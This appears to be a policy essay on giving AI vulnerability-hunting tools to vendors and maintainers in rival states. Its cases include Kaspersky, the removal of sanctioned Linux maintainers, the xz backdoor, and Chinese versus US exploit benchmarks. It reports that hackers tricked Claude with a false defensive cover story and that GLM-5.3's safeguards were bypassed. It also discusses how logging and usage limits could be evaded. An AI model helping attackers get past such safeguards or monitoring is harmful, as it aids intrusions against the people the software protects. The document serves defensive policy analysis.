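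The ban stopped new sales on July 20, 2024, and all updates to American customers on September 29. It exempted Kaspersky's threat intelligence reports, training and advice, as long as they were purely informational. (CISA's *BOD 17-01*, the official web copy of the 2017 order, now wrongly describes the 2024 ban as having no exceptions.) The US government therefore treated Kaspersky's software and its research differently, a distinction much like the one between tools and findings.

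The government also put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, and sanctioned 12 Kaspersky managers, according to KKMP's *U.S. Sanctions and Export Control Measures against Kaspersky Lab*. It has since removed one manager from the sanctions list, bne IntelliNews reports.

### What Kaspersky has found

The bureau argued that a product can protect individual customers well and still make the country less safe. It didn't claim that Kaspersky was bad at its job. A 2017 US intelligence memo, which a reader quotes under Schneier (2024), *2017 ODNI Memo on Kaspersky Labs*, likewise acknowledged that reviewers consistently ranked the antivirus among the best in the world.

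In its lawsuit, Kaspersky listed investigations of hackers who spoke Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish, including groups with suspected links to Russian intelligence. Its willingness to publish on Russian-speaking groups counts against the idea that it simply shields Moscow, but this isn't conclusive because outsiders don't know what the company found and chose not to publish.

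In June 2023 Kaspersky revealed that someone had hacked its employees' iPhones. An invisible message infected each phone without the owner touching anything. The attack, which Kaspersky named Operation Triangulation, chained four zero-days, one of which used an undocumented hardware feature of Apple's chips. Apple patched the flaws for every iPhone user, including those in the US government. Kaspersky didn't say who was responsible, but on the day it first published, the FSB accused Apple of working with the NSA, which Apple denied.

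In March 2025 Kaspersky detected another attack, in which hackers sent Russian journalists, universities and government bodies invitations to a real academic forum. Clicking the link in Chrome was enough to infect a Windows computer. Its researchers worked out how the attackers had escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and reported the flaw to Google, which patched it within days. That October, they linked the attackers to spyware made by the Italian company Memento Labs. More recently they described Umbrij, a tool the group ToddyCat used to get into corporate Gmail accounts by stealing login tokens.

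Both zero-day attacks hit targets in Russia, where American security companies have few customers and so might have missed them. The strongest argument for keeping Kaspersky involved in defense is that it can see attacks others can't, and the resulting patches protect everyone. But it found these flaws by detecting attacks in progress and reported them without any special access to American AI. The benefit came from information that flowed out of Russia, which an AI developer can accept without sending anything back.

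### What happened to American users

Kaspersky announced in July 2024 that it would close its American business. That September it handed its US customers, reportedly about a million of them, to UltraAV, an antivirus product from the American company Pango. On many Windows computers, Kaspersky's software removed itself and UltraAV appeared in its place. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, but some hadn't realized it would happen automatically and thought they had a virus.

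The transfer was probably better for most people than keeping an antivirus program that stopped receiving updates on September 29. But it also proved the government's point about silent updates, because a company in Moscow had replaced one program with another on a huge number of American computers without asking each owner, and it could have installed something much worse the same way.

American customers could switch because other companies make antivirus software. The ban, like Microsoft's limits on its early warnings, is therefore a better precedent for security companies than for manufacturers. It didn't remove Kaspersky's software from the rest of the world, so flaws in the company's products still matter to a lot of people. *Kaspersky Lab*, an encyclopedia article, gives the company's 2024 revenue as $822 million.

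### Safeguards that would carry over to AI access

Anthropic's terms of sale already bar Kaspersky because it is based in Moscow. An AI developer considering an exception could use equivalents of several safeguards from this case, but they would fail in different ways if the FSB made a demand.

| Safeguard | What it mostly prevents | What the FSB could still demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted use | Theft of the model itself | Answers that staff have saved |
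| Logging | Large searches that have no defensive purpose | Flaws found during ordinary work |
| Own-code limit | Searches of other companies' software | Unpatched flaws in Kaspersky's products |
| Code inspection | Backdoors in the versions inspected | Anything the company knows |
| Reports only after a patch | Early warning of a flaw | Details that help attack unpatched machines |

Kaspersky's antivirus runs on the customer's computer, but the company controls it from abroad. Hosted use of an AI model would avoid this problem because the American developer controls the model.

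Logging also helps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one of them, a case of illicit copying, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. That is encouraging, though Anthropic can only report the misuse it noticed. Logging would be least effective against the kind of misuse that matters most here. If an analyst asks the model to explain a Chrome exploit and an FSB officer collects the answer the next day, the developer's log would show only the analyst's request, which is normal defensive work.

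Limiting the tool to a company's own code suits a router maker much better than a security company. Kaspersky could use it to repair its antivirus, but its analysts couldn't use it on Chrome or the iPhone, where they have done the most good. The remaining risk might be fairly small. According to US intelligence, the FSB can already order Kaspersky to modify its software. If so, a secret flaw in that software would add little to the FSB's power over Kaspersky's customers, though it would make an attack easier to deny.

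None of these safeguards stops the state from demanding information the company already has. The only reliable protections are to withhold information from the company until the danger has mostly passed, or to move its people, code and ownership all out of Russia. Moving servers to Switzerland wasn't enough, because the engineers and the owner stayed in Russia.

Kaspersky could contribute what it sees without getting access to the model. When it catches an exploit, it could send a sample to the maker of the affected software, or to a security company with approved access. The recipient would use the model to find any related flaws. It would send Kaspersky only a rule for detecting the attack, and share the rest of its findings after the patch. Kaspersky's customers would wait longer for protection than if its own analysts had the model, but the FSB could get little from the company beyond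 the exploit Kaspersky had already caught.

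## Open-source maintainers in sanctioned countries

Only Kaspersky could change its antivirus software, but a developer in Toronto can find a flaw in an open-source project run from Moscow and write the repair. The project's maintainer still decides which changes go into the official version, and that maintainer may live in a rival state or work for a company under sanctions.

### How open-source projects handle changes

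The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system in most servers, Android phones and many routers. A developer who wants to change it posts a patch to a public mailing list. The maintainer of that part of the code reviews the patch, often asks for improvements, and passes it upward until it reaches Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. Companies and volunteer groups that package Linux into complete systems, called distributions, then deliver the change to their users.

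The Linux kernel's MAINTAINERS file lists where developers should send patches. According to the kernel's *List of maintainers*, "Supported" code has someone paid to look after it, "Odd Fixes" code has a maintainer with little time for it, and "Orphan" code has no maintainer.

Security flaws usually go through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, or to a closed list such as distros@, where distributions prepare updates before the flaw becomes public. Access to such a list would be far more useful to a spy than a single bug report, because it gives early warning of flaws in many projects.

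In smaller projects, one person may write the code, approve changes and publish releases, while thousands of companies depend on the software without knowing who that person is.

### The Linux removals of October 2024

On October 18, 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, posted a patch that removed eleven people from the kernel's MAINTAINERS file. He cited "various compliance requirements" and wrote that they could return if they provided "sufficient documentation." Some press accounts, including Tux Machines' *Linus Torvalds affirms expulsion of Russian maintainers* (2024), put the number at about a dozen.

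The eleven maintained fairly specialized code, such as drivers for TV tuner cards, support for the old Alpha processor, and an old protocol for private network connections. Ten of them used email addresses ending in .ru. A commenter on the Linux news site LWN.net, kirr (2024), searched the earlier version of the file and pointed out in *It was EVERYONE who have .ru in their domain to be removed* that everyone with such an address had been removed. The eleventh, Serge Semin, used a Gmail address but maintained drivers for chips from the Russian company Baikal Electronics.

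Other developers objected, mostly to the secrecy. Uytterhoeven (2024), in *Re*, replied to the patch by asking what the requirements were and worried that such vague wording would allow abuse. Uytterhoeven also noticed that the patch had mistakenly deleted the whole entry for some drivers, including the mailing list address, so people fixing those drivers later would forget to tell the list. Biscuit (2024), in *[PATCH] Revert "MAINTAINERS*, proposed restoring everyone, complaining that the removals had gone in with an unrelated batch of changes and without review on the list.

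Torvalds refused to revert the change on October 23. In *Re* (Torvalds, 2024), he blamed Russian troll factories for much of the protest, wrote that the requirements were "not just a US thing," and added that as a Finn he would not support Russian aggression. He made the general reason clear but did not explain why it applied to these eleven people.

A fuller explanation came the next day, after Semin announced that he was leaving. In his farewell message, *Official statement regarding recent Greg’ commit 6e90b675cf942e from Serge Semin*, he wrote that a senior maintainer had mentioned sanctions and told him to talk to his company's lawyer. He had no company lawyer, because he had worked on the kernel as a volunteer for more than a year. James Bottomley, another kernel developer, apologized for how the project had handled the removals. According to the legal advice he summarized in *Re* (Bottomley,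 2024), nobody may be listed in MAINTAINERS if their employer is on the SDN list, the US Treasury's list of sanctioned parties, or is owned or controlled by a listed company. He told Semin that Semin's employer was on the list.

Commenters sammythesnake and geert (2024), in the same LWN.net thread as kirr, thought Semin's employer was Baikal Electronics, which is on the list but went bankrupt in 2023. If they were right, the rule may have applied to Semin because of a company that had already gone bankrupt.

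heise online's *Dismissed Linux maintainers* took Bottomley's message as proof that the project hadn't simply been suspicious of Russians. That is too generous. By December, Uytterhoeven, writing as geert (2024), in *Public statement from LF Legal etc.?*, was still waiting for a public apology to the people removed in error. One of the eleven, Abylay Ospan, had returned to the file within two test releases, as kirr's thread records. The likeliest explanation is that someone took out everyone with a Russian address and left each person to prove that they could come back.

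In a social media exchange with tusooa, monsieuricon, a senior member of the Linux Foundation's staff giving a personal view, defended the removals as based on employment, not ethnicity. The staff member also said large American companies worry that if their engineers improve code maintained by a sanctioned company's employee, the government might treat the work as a benefit to that company. Another participant disputed that everyone removed had worked for a sanctioned firm.

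### What the removed developers could still do

Developers who lost their MAINTAINERS entries could still read the code and post patches. A commenter, olof (2024), in *People required to comply*, gave a sensible reason for treating maintainers differently from people who submit patches. Other developers have to contact a maintainer, sometimes privately, while submitters post their patches in public.

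Ivan Kokshaysky, one of the eleven, kept contributing. In early 2025 he wrote a fix for the Alpha version of the kernel, which was misaligning data in memory, and this had recently caused corruption. In *Re* (Rozycki, 2025), another developer thanked him, offered to test the fix, and asked him to have it added to older kernels too. The fix, Kokshaysky (2025), in *[PATCH] alpha*, went into the official kernel that February.

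Semin stopped sending patches. He wrote that even if he still could, he no longer wanted to do so as a volunteer. A project that removes a maintainer for legal reasons can therefore also lose contributions that the law would still have allowed.

QEMU, a program that simulates computers and underlies many cloud services, made similar removals in March 2025. A change to its *MAINTAINERS* file (Bennée, 2025) removed two maintainers, one at the Russian computer maker YADRO and one at the research institute ISPRAS. It named the sanctioned organizations and linked to their entries on the sanctions list, so the reason was fairly clear. The change left one small driver without a maintainer and lowered the status of a feature for recording and replaying a simulated machine from "Supported" to "Odd Fixes."

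### The Linux Foundation's guidance

The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel and many other projects, published advice in January 2025. According to the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025), most US sanctions exempt "informational materials," and source code appears to qualify. Providing a service to a sanctioned party is a different matter. The foundation applies that distinction to a developer who works for a company on the SDN list, or for one that listed parties own by half or more:

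| What happens | The foundation's reading |
| --- | --- |
| The developer sends an unsolicited patch for a general bug | The project may edit it and use it |
| A maintainer discusses improvements with the developer | Probably a prohibited service |
| A maintainer asks the developer to write or change code | Outside the exemption |
| The patch makes the sanctioned company's own chip work | Likely a problem |
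| The same patch arrives from someone else's account | Still likely a problem |
| The project requires a signed contributor agreement | The developer can't sign one |

Much of this is careful interpretation, because the Treasury has never issued clear guidance on open source. The foundation notes that the SDN list is separate from the Commerce Department's Entity List. These sanctions therefore allow a Huawei engineer to remain a maintainer unless the Treasury also puts Huawei on the SDN list.

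The third row is difficult for security work because a flaw report is in effect a request to change code. On the foundation's reading, an American project can accept a repair from a sanctioned company's employee but may get into trouble for asking that person for one. The guidance doesn't discuss flaw reports directly, and a lawyer might well distinguish a bare warning from a request, but a volunteer maintainer in the United States is unlikely to hire a lawyer to settle the question.

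Heather Meeker, an open-source licensing lawyer quoted in Slashdot's *US Blocks Open Source 'Help' From These Countries*, said that small companies usually ignore sanctions regulations because they lack the resources to analyze them. Large, well-run projects are probably the most cautious about contact with sanctioned maintainers.

### easyjson and fast-glob

Sanctions lists give little information about how much Western governments depend on code maintained in Russia. Hunted Labs, an American company that sells software for tracing the origins of code, publicized two cases of such dependence in 2025.

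Easyjson is a package that converts data to and from JSON, a common format for exchanging information between programs. In *The Russian Open Source Project That We Can't Live Without*, Hunted Labs describes finding the package while using its own product for a customer. Cyber Security News' *Critical Open Source Easyjson Library Under Full Control of Russian Company* identifies the customer as a US government client and reports that developers in Moscow affiliated with VK, a large Russian internet company, made over 85% of the changes to easyjson. Government networks and large American companies use easyjson, often because another package includes it.

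Hunted Labs found no malicious code in the current version of easyjson, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Widely used Easyjson tool tied to Russia’s VK poses national security risk*. It was concerned that state-owned entities control VK, whose chief executive is under US and EU sanctions, and that Moscow could have harmful code added later. Most of the development happened before 2020, so a sudden burst of changes should stand out to anyone monitoring the project.

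In August 2025 Hunted Labs reported on fast-glob, a utility that finds files whose names match a pattern. Its sole maintainer is Denis Malinochkin, who lives near Moscow and works for the Russian technology company Yandex. Today's General Counsel's *Department of Defense is Relying on Russian-Maintained Node.js Tool* (2025) reports that fast-glob is downloaded more than 79 million times a week and that over 5,000 public projects depend on it. According to Slashdot's *Defense Department Reportedly Relies On Utility Written by Russian Dev*, more than 30 US Defense Department systems used it, and there was no evidence of malicious activity.

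Malinochkin replied that nobody had asked him to manipulate the project and that anyone could inspect the code, which makes no network connections. As of October 2026, the open-source package tracker ecosyste.ms still listed him as the owner and as a Yandex engineer, with new code published that month.

Hunted Labs benefits from alarm about foreign code. It launched in March 2025, a month before its easyjson report, and the investment firm Red Cell Partners names it as a portfolio company in *Hunting for Malicious Threats in Open Source Code*. Red Cell Partners also highlights a later directive from Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, against buying software susceptible to adversarial foreign influence. Who maintains the packages is easy to check, so the commercial interest casts little doubt on those facts. It is a better reason to be careful about concluding that a package threatens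 national security because a Russian maintains it.

### The xz backdoor

The best argument for worrying about maintainers is an attack that screening by country would not have caught. On March 29, 2024, Andres Freund, a software developer, disclosed a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool. He had noticed that remote logins on his test system were using too much processing power. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reported that a login attempt that normally failed in 0.3 seconds was taking 0.8.

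Most of the malicious code was hidden in two files that looked like damaged or ordinary test data. The short script that activated it was not in the public source code, only in the release files, the packaged copies that distributions download. When a distribution built xz from those files, the script unpacked the hidden code and inserted it. On many systems the program that handles remote logins loads part of xz, so the backdoor could take over a step in checking a user's key. Freund hadn't worked out exactly what it did there, but thought it probably let an attacker in without authorization.

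The person who added the files had authority over the project and spent weeks corresponding with distributions about "fixes" for errors that the backdoor caused. Freund considered it possible, but less likely, that someone had hacked this person's computer. Trust in one project can also carry over to others. Delalande (2024) pointed out in *Re* that the same person had been involved in a recent series of Linux kernel patches.

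Freund found the backdoor by measuring what the software did, and his disclosure doesn't mention anyone's nationality. A foreign intelligence service that wants to control a package can more easily invent a contributor with a Canadian name and a Gmail address than pressure a developer whose public profile lists a Russian employer.

The case also weakens Malinochkin's defense. Public code is a safeguard only if the released package matches it and someone inspects it. The same is true of packages maintained in the United States, so this isn't evidence against Malinochkin.

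Freund did not report the backdoor to the xz project, because the project appeared to be involved. Telling the maintainer first, as is usual, would have warned the attacker. He instead told Debian's security team and then the distros@ mailing list, and a distribution notified CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. The versions with the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release systems.

### Employer, residence and nationality

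A maintainer's employer mostly determines what sanctions law allows, but the maintainer's place of residence is better evidence of who can apply pressure. Russian officials can visit a developer in Kazan whether or not the developer works for a sanctioned company. A passport is also weak evidence of who can apply pressure, since it would count against a Russian who left the country in protest and in favor of a German who secretly takes money from Russian intelligence.

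In the Linux episode, the legal advice was about employers, but the removals followed email addresses, which are a rough sign of residence. A commenter in the exchange between tusooa and monsieuricon argued that removal might protect the developers, since their government could no longer force them to tamper with the kernel. The argument has some merit, but it applies only to people living within that government's reach, and they could still tamper by submitting patches that look harmless.

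### Four choices for one maintainer

Suppose a developer in Novosibirsk maintains a package for reading image files that 5,000 other projects use. An American security firm's AI model finds a flaw in it that lets an attacker take control of a server with a specially made image. Neither the developer nor their employer is on any sanctions list.

One option is to give the maintainer the tool. Anthropic lets individual open-source maintainers apply for its lowest tier of access, but its terms of sale would rule out someone living in Russia. Access would help the maintainer check each new version before release. The case is weaker than for a router maker, though, because outsiders can already scan the complete source code and lose little by working without the author. The maintainer could also use the tool to search other people's code for flaws, and a malicious maintainer, like the one at xz,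 could test whether a backdoor would escape notice before publishing it.

A foundation could scan the code and send the maintainer a patch. Because the source is open, the foundation can write and test the patch before contacting anyone, which it can't do for a router with closed-source software. Maintainers have been slow to patch the flaws that Anthropic reports, so a finished patch would help a lot. The maintainer, and possibly Russian intelligence, would still learn of the flaw before the public, but only by the day or two needed to review a short patch. Unlike access to the AI tool, the report would reveal only one flaw, in the maintainer's own package. Once the patch is public, users in Russia, Iran and the United States can all install it without an account with an AI company.

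If the maintainer worked for an SDN company, the foundation would have to avoid discussing the patch. It could post the patch publicly without comment, but attackers would see it before the maintainer had released a new version. Telling the big distributions first, as Freund did, would protect their users, but many of the 5,000 projects would probably download the package directly from the maintainer and stay exposed.

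One option is to **fork the project**, which means that someone else copies the code and maintains it under a new name. The license allows this, and no sanctions lawyer has to approve contact with the maintainer in Novosibirsk. But a fork starts with the same flaws, and each of the 5,000 projects has to switch to it. Switching is slow even when a good substitute exists. Tinyglobby, an alternative to fast-glob from a different developer, has existed since July 2024, and ecosyste.ms showed it with 543 stars (a kind of bookmark) in August 2026, against 2,827 for fast-glob. Stars don't measure use, but fast-glob clearly hasn't disappeared. A package like easyjson would be easier to fork because it changes so little.

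Leaving a flaw unfixed in a popular package is probably the worst choice, because attackers can download the same source code and search it with their own models. A company can protect itself from a malicious update by continuing to use a version it has already inspected, but that version still contains the flaw.

For the developer in Novosibirsk, the foundation's patch is the best of these options, with a fork kept ready in case the maintainer doesn't respond or releases something suspicious. The foundation could also offer a second maintainer from another country and employer, require both to approve each release, and build the release files automatically from the public code. These steps would make it much harder for the FSB to backdoor the package by intimidating one developer, and would also have hindered whoever attacked xz.

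## How much access would add to a rival's offensive capability

If the developer in Novosibirsk had an AI security tool, Russian intelligence could order them to search other people's code with it. The harm would depend on what Russian hackers can already do. Offensive uplift is the difference between what a rival state can do with access and without it.

Testing an American model alone can't show how dangerous it would be to share, because the danger also depends on what tools the recipient already has. Suppose a state's hackers could build ten working exploits a month with the model and seven with their best existing tools (these numbers are invented). Access would add three a month. For a state with no such tools, it would add almost ten.

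### What China can do without access

China has been trying to automate the search for software flaws for almost a decade. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) counts at least seven government-backed contests since 2017 in which teams' programs competed to find, exploit and patch flaws. A bureau of the Ministry of State Security helped supervise the first contest, and a Chinese military university won it. By 2021 a military laboratory was running its own contest. Cary found, however, that nobody had yet combined the techniques into a complete tool.

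360 Security Technology says its AI has advanced much further. In April 2026, Insurance Journal reported the company's claim that an AI agent had found close to 1,000 unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office (*China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos*). By June, 360 claimed that its new tool, Tulongfeng, had found 3,432. Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them, according to Quartz (2026), and Reuters could not verify the claims.

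Those 105 are about 3% of the total, but this percentage doesn't measure accuracy, because the authorities may have checked only some of the flaws. Anthropic's figure in November was 16% by the same crude measure, since outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of its suspected flaws.

SecurityWeek reports that Eugenio Benincasa, who analyzed 360's claims for the research group Natto Thoughts, thinks they suggest 360's ability to find flaws is similar to that of Mythos. But he doesn't think the two systems work alike. According to *AI vulnerability scanning*, he finds Google's Big Sleep a more realistic comparison because it speeds up individual stages of the search without running the whole process alone.

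Zhou Hongyi, 360's founder, estimated in June that Chinese models were 20% to 30% behind American ones in basic capability. The Decoder reports that 360 tries to make up the difference by combining models with security expertise and automated tools. This probably works to some extent. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk, because attackers use a system of software around the model. But a team with a good system would also get more out of a better model, so 360's tools don't show that access would add little.

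Axios pointed out in June that researchers without such a model could already find many of the bugs that Mythos was finding. A rival gains nothing from finding a flaw with Mythos if its own staff would have found it the same week by older methods.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The best public evidence comes from tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

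In the press article *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*, Mallett (2026) reported researchers' claims that GLM-5.2 could detect flaws as well as Mythos. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models in cyber work overall. Both assessments could be right, since finding a flaw is only the first part of an attack.

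Later in July the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the later parts. One test, ExploitBench, gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measured how far it got toward taking control of the target. The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Average steps completed in the network attack |
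| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 11 |

The leading US models gained full control in 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI had turned off the US models' safeguards, which makes the comparison more relevant to early access because approved users get looser safeguards than the public does.

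These results show how a lag in months can understate a gap in capability. American models had made a large jump in April, so in July models half a year behind built no complete exploits, while the leading ones built many. Zhou Hongyi's figure of 20% to 30% also depends heavily on the test. On ExploitBench, the better of the two Chinese models scored less than half as much as the leading American ones.

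In August, Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). If Zhipu ran the test as the institutes had, the gap with July's leading American models had narrowed from 44 points to 22. Japan's AI safety institute also found a large improvement, with GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

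Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the two models as close but not equal. These findings would put the lag at a little over four months, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April to Zhipu's announcement of GLM-5.3 in August.

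Epoch AI, a research group, estimates a longer lag of six to seven months for open-weight models. Its estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is based on an index of cyber ability, while Anthropic's comparison was about exploits. In October, the security firm Irregular also found limits in what open models can do. GLM-5.3 had the best result of any openly available model Irregular had tested, completing three of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). An attacker would need a more reliable tool.

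A reasonable estimate of the lag in late 2026 is four to seven months. It could be shorter for Chinese intelligence agencies if they have models that no company has released. Russia, Iran and North Korea can also download GLM-5.3, so access would add less to their abilities than it would have in April.

GLM-5.3 also gave Chinese security companies their own head start. Zhipu delayed the public release of the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ChinaTechNews reports that Zhipu, with universities and security companies including Qi An Xin and Venustech, used the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including some in Windows, Android and macOS. Chinese experts can evidently find flaws in Western products without being granted access by Anthropic.

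### How state-linked hackers have used American models

In early 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft identified users linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The users mostly wanted help with research, translation, phishing messages and simple code, and OpenAI judged that its models gave them little they couldn't get from ordinary tools.

According to Anthropic's report on the Chinese spying campaign of autumn 2025, Claude did most of the work in attacks on about 30 organizations, a few of which succeeded. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were doing defensive testing. An approved vendor wouldn't need a false cover story. Booz Allen adds that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in one Asian country.

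These cases show that state-linked hackers will use American models despite the risk of detection, which suggests that they gain something from doing so. The cases don't show how much the hackers would have achieved with Chinese models instead.

The suspicion that a China-linked group reached Mythos is weaker evidence. It is unconfirmed, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. If it is correct, the damage depends on how long the group had access and what it saved. By autumn, the group could have downloaded a model almost as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, so its lasting gain would be any flaws it had saved that no one else had discovered, or enough of the model's answers to train another one.

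### Why a spy might choose the weaker model

The provider of an American model can read the requests hackers send to it, but hackers can avoid this by running GLM-5.3 on a private server. Travis Lanham, chief technology officer of the security company Armadin, told Mallett that an attacker could run GLM-5.3's predecessor with "zero visibility to any provider or defender." Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu added safeguards to GLM-5.3, including training it to reject malicious requests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

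Privacy matters most during an attack. Someone breaking into a foreign ministry would be reluctant to reveal the target to an American company, particularly one with engineers at the NSA. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks private models could let hackers manage teams of AI agents through an entire break-in, from first entry to spreading across the victim's network.

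A spy has less need for secrecy when searching for flaws than when exploiting them, because a request to examine Chrome looks the same whether the user wants to repair it or attack it. The spy could use the American model to find a flaw and a private Chinese model to exploit it, so access would add to a rival's offensive capability mainly by helping it find flaws.

### How uplift depends on the recipient

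An intelligence service could use nearly all of a better model's extra ability because it already has skilled hackers and a list of targets. But it also already has the best tools, so the model may add less to what it can do. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger, which is a good reason to keep the model away from any national response team that shares staff or data with an intelligence service.

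A camera maker with three security engineers has almost no capability of its own, so access would increase it enormously. That is mostly a benefit, because the engineers would use it to repair cameras. The risk is what its government could do through the company's account but not with the government's own tools. If the account was normally used to examine camera firmware and someone suddenly used it to search Windows for vulnerabilities, the provider should notice. The same search from a security company such as 360 or Kaspersky would look like ordinary work.

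A lone maintainer needs to examine only one project, so a provider could set a very low usage limit without hindering that work. One such account would add almost nothing to a state's offensive capability. But a state that pressured or invented a thousand maintainers could combine their allowances. This is plausible, since Chinese labs allegedly used fake accounts to copy Claude.

### Limits on code, volume and output

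Limiting which code a vendor can scan reduces the uplift the most. If a camera maker from a rival state could scan only its own code, its government couldn't use the account to search Windows for flaws. The government could still demand the flaws found in the cameras, and the tool would find more of them, so the remaining uplift is the chance to attack cameras before their owners install the patch.

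Token limits hinder long attacks more than the search for a single flaw. UK AISI allowed models up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short hacking task and 100 million for the simulated network attack. A cap of 20 million tokens a month would rule out a full run of the network attack but still allow eight full-length attempts at a short task, and a single good zero-day may be all an intelligence service wants. The cap could also stop an honest vendor from scanning a large product. Price would not deter a state, since a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

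Providers could limit output by showing the vendor a description of a flaw and a suggested repair, but no exploit code. This safeguard is weaker than it was in July, when Kimi K3 couldn't turn any of 41 known flaws into full control of the target. GLM-5.3 can now build complete exploits, so an intelligence service could give it the description and have it write the exploit code. Human experts could always do this, but they took longer. Providers should still withhold exploit code, since even a few days' delay helps if the vendor patches quickly.

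### If the lag shrinks

A shorter lag reduces the risk of including foreign vendors, but it also leaves less time to repair products before attackers catch up. The risk and the benefit may fall at different rates.

Suppose again that access to one American model gives a rival three more exploits a month until it has an equal model. Suppose also that a router maker needs two months to learn the tool, write patches and get them onto most of its devices.

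| Lag | Exploits that access adds | Protected time before attackers catch up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 18 | 4 months |
| 3 months | 9 | 1 month |
| 2 months | 6 | None |

When the lag falls from six months to three, the uplift halves but the protected time falls by three quarters, from four months to one. This is because the router maker loses two months in either case, while the state's hackers can use an exploit as soon as they have it. A shorter lag is therefore a poor reason to give slow vendors the tool. Sending them findings makes more sense, because an outside firm that already uses the tool can start scanning today. A vendor that could do everything in two weeks would still have two and a half months of protection with a three-month lag.

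The table covers only one model. If the vendor also got each new model on release, its government would keep an advantage for as long as American models stayed ahead. Another jump like the one in April 2026 would increase that advantage, even if Chinese companies still caught up in six months.

Blocking illicit copying could also increase how much access adds to a rival's offensive capability. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, better enforcement would slow Chinese developers, and each approved account would become more useful to the Chinese state. A provider should therefore repeat the comparison with every major release, testing the newest Chinese model against the exact version, safeguards and limits the vendor would get.

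## What export controls, sanctions and ownership rules allow

An American AI developer that decided it could safely give a Chinese router maker limited access to its model would still have to check whether doing so was legal. Legality depends on what the developer sends and whether the vendor or its owners are on a government list. It also depends on whether letting a foreigner use a model on an American server counts as an export, which lawyers dispute. The US government treated such use as an export for 18 days in June 2026.

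### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to Anthropic quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

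On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. A report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

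American defenders therefore lost access along with foreign ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients that companies also had to check more than their own staff's logins, because a foreign contractor might unknowingly reach a restricted model through a coding tool or an automated agent.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter against the order. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research." Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, argued in SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* for assuming that attackers already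 have such models or slightly older ones, and said that only defenders obey the rules.

On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions. They asked, among other things, whether freely downloadable models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court to overturn the order.

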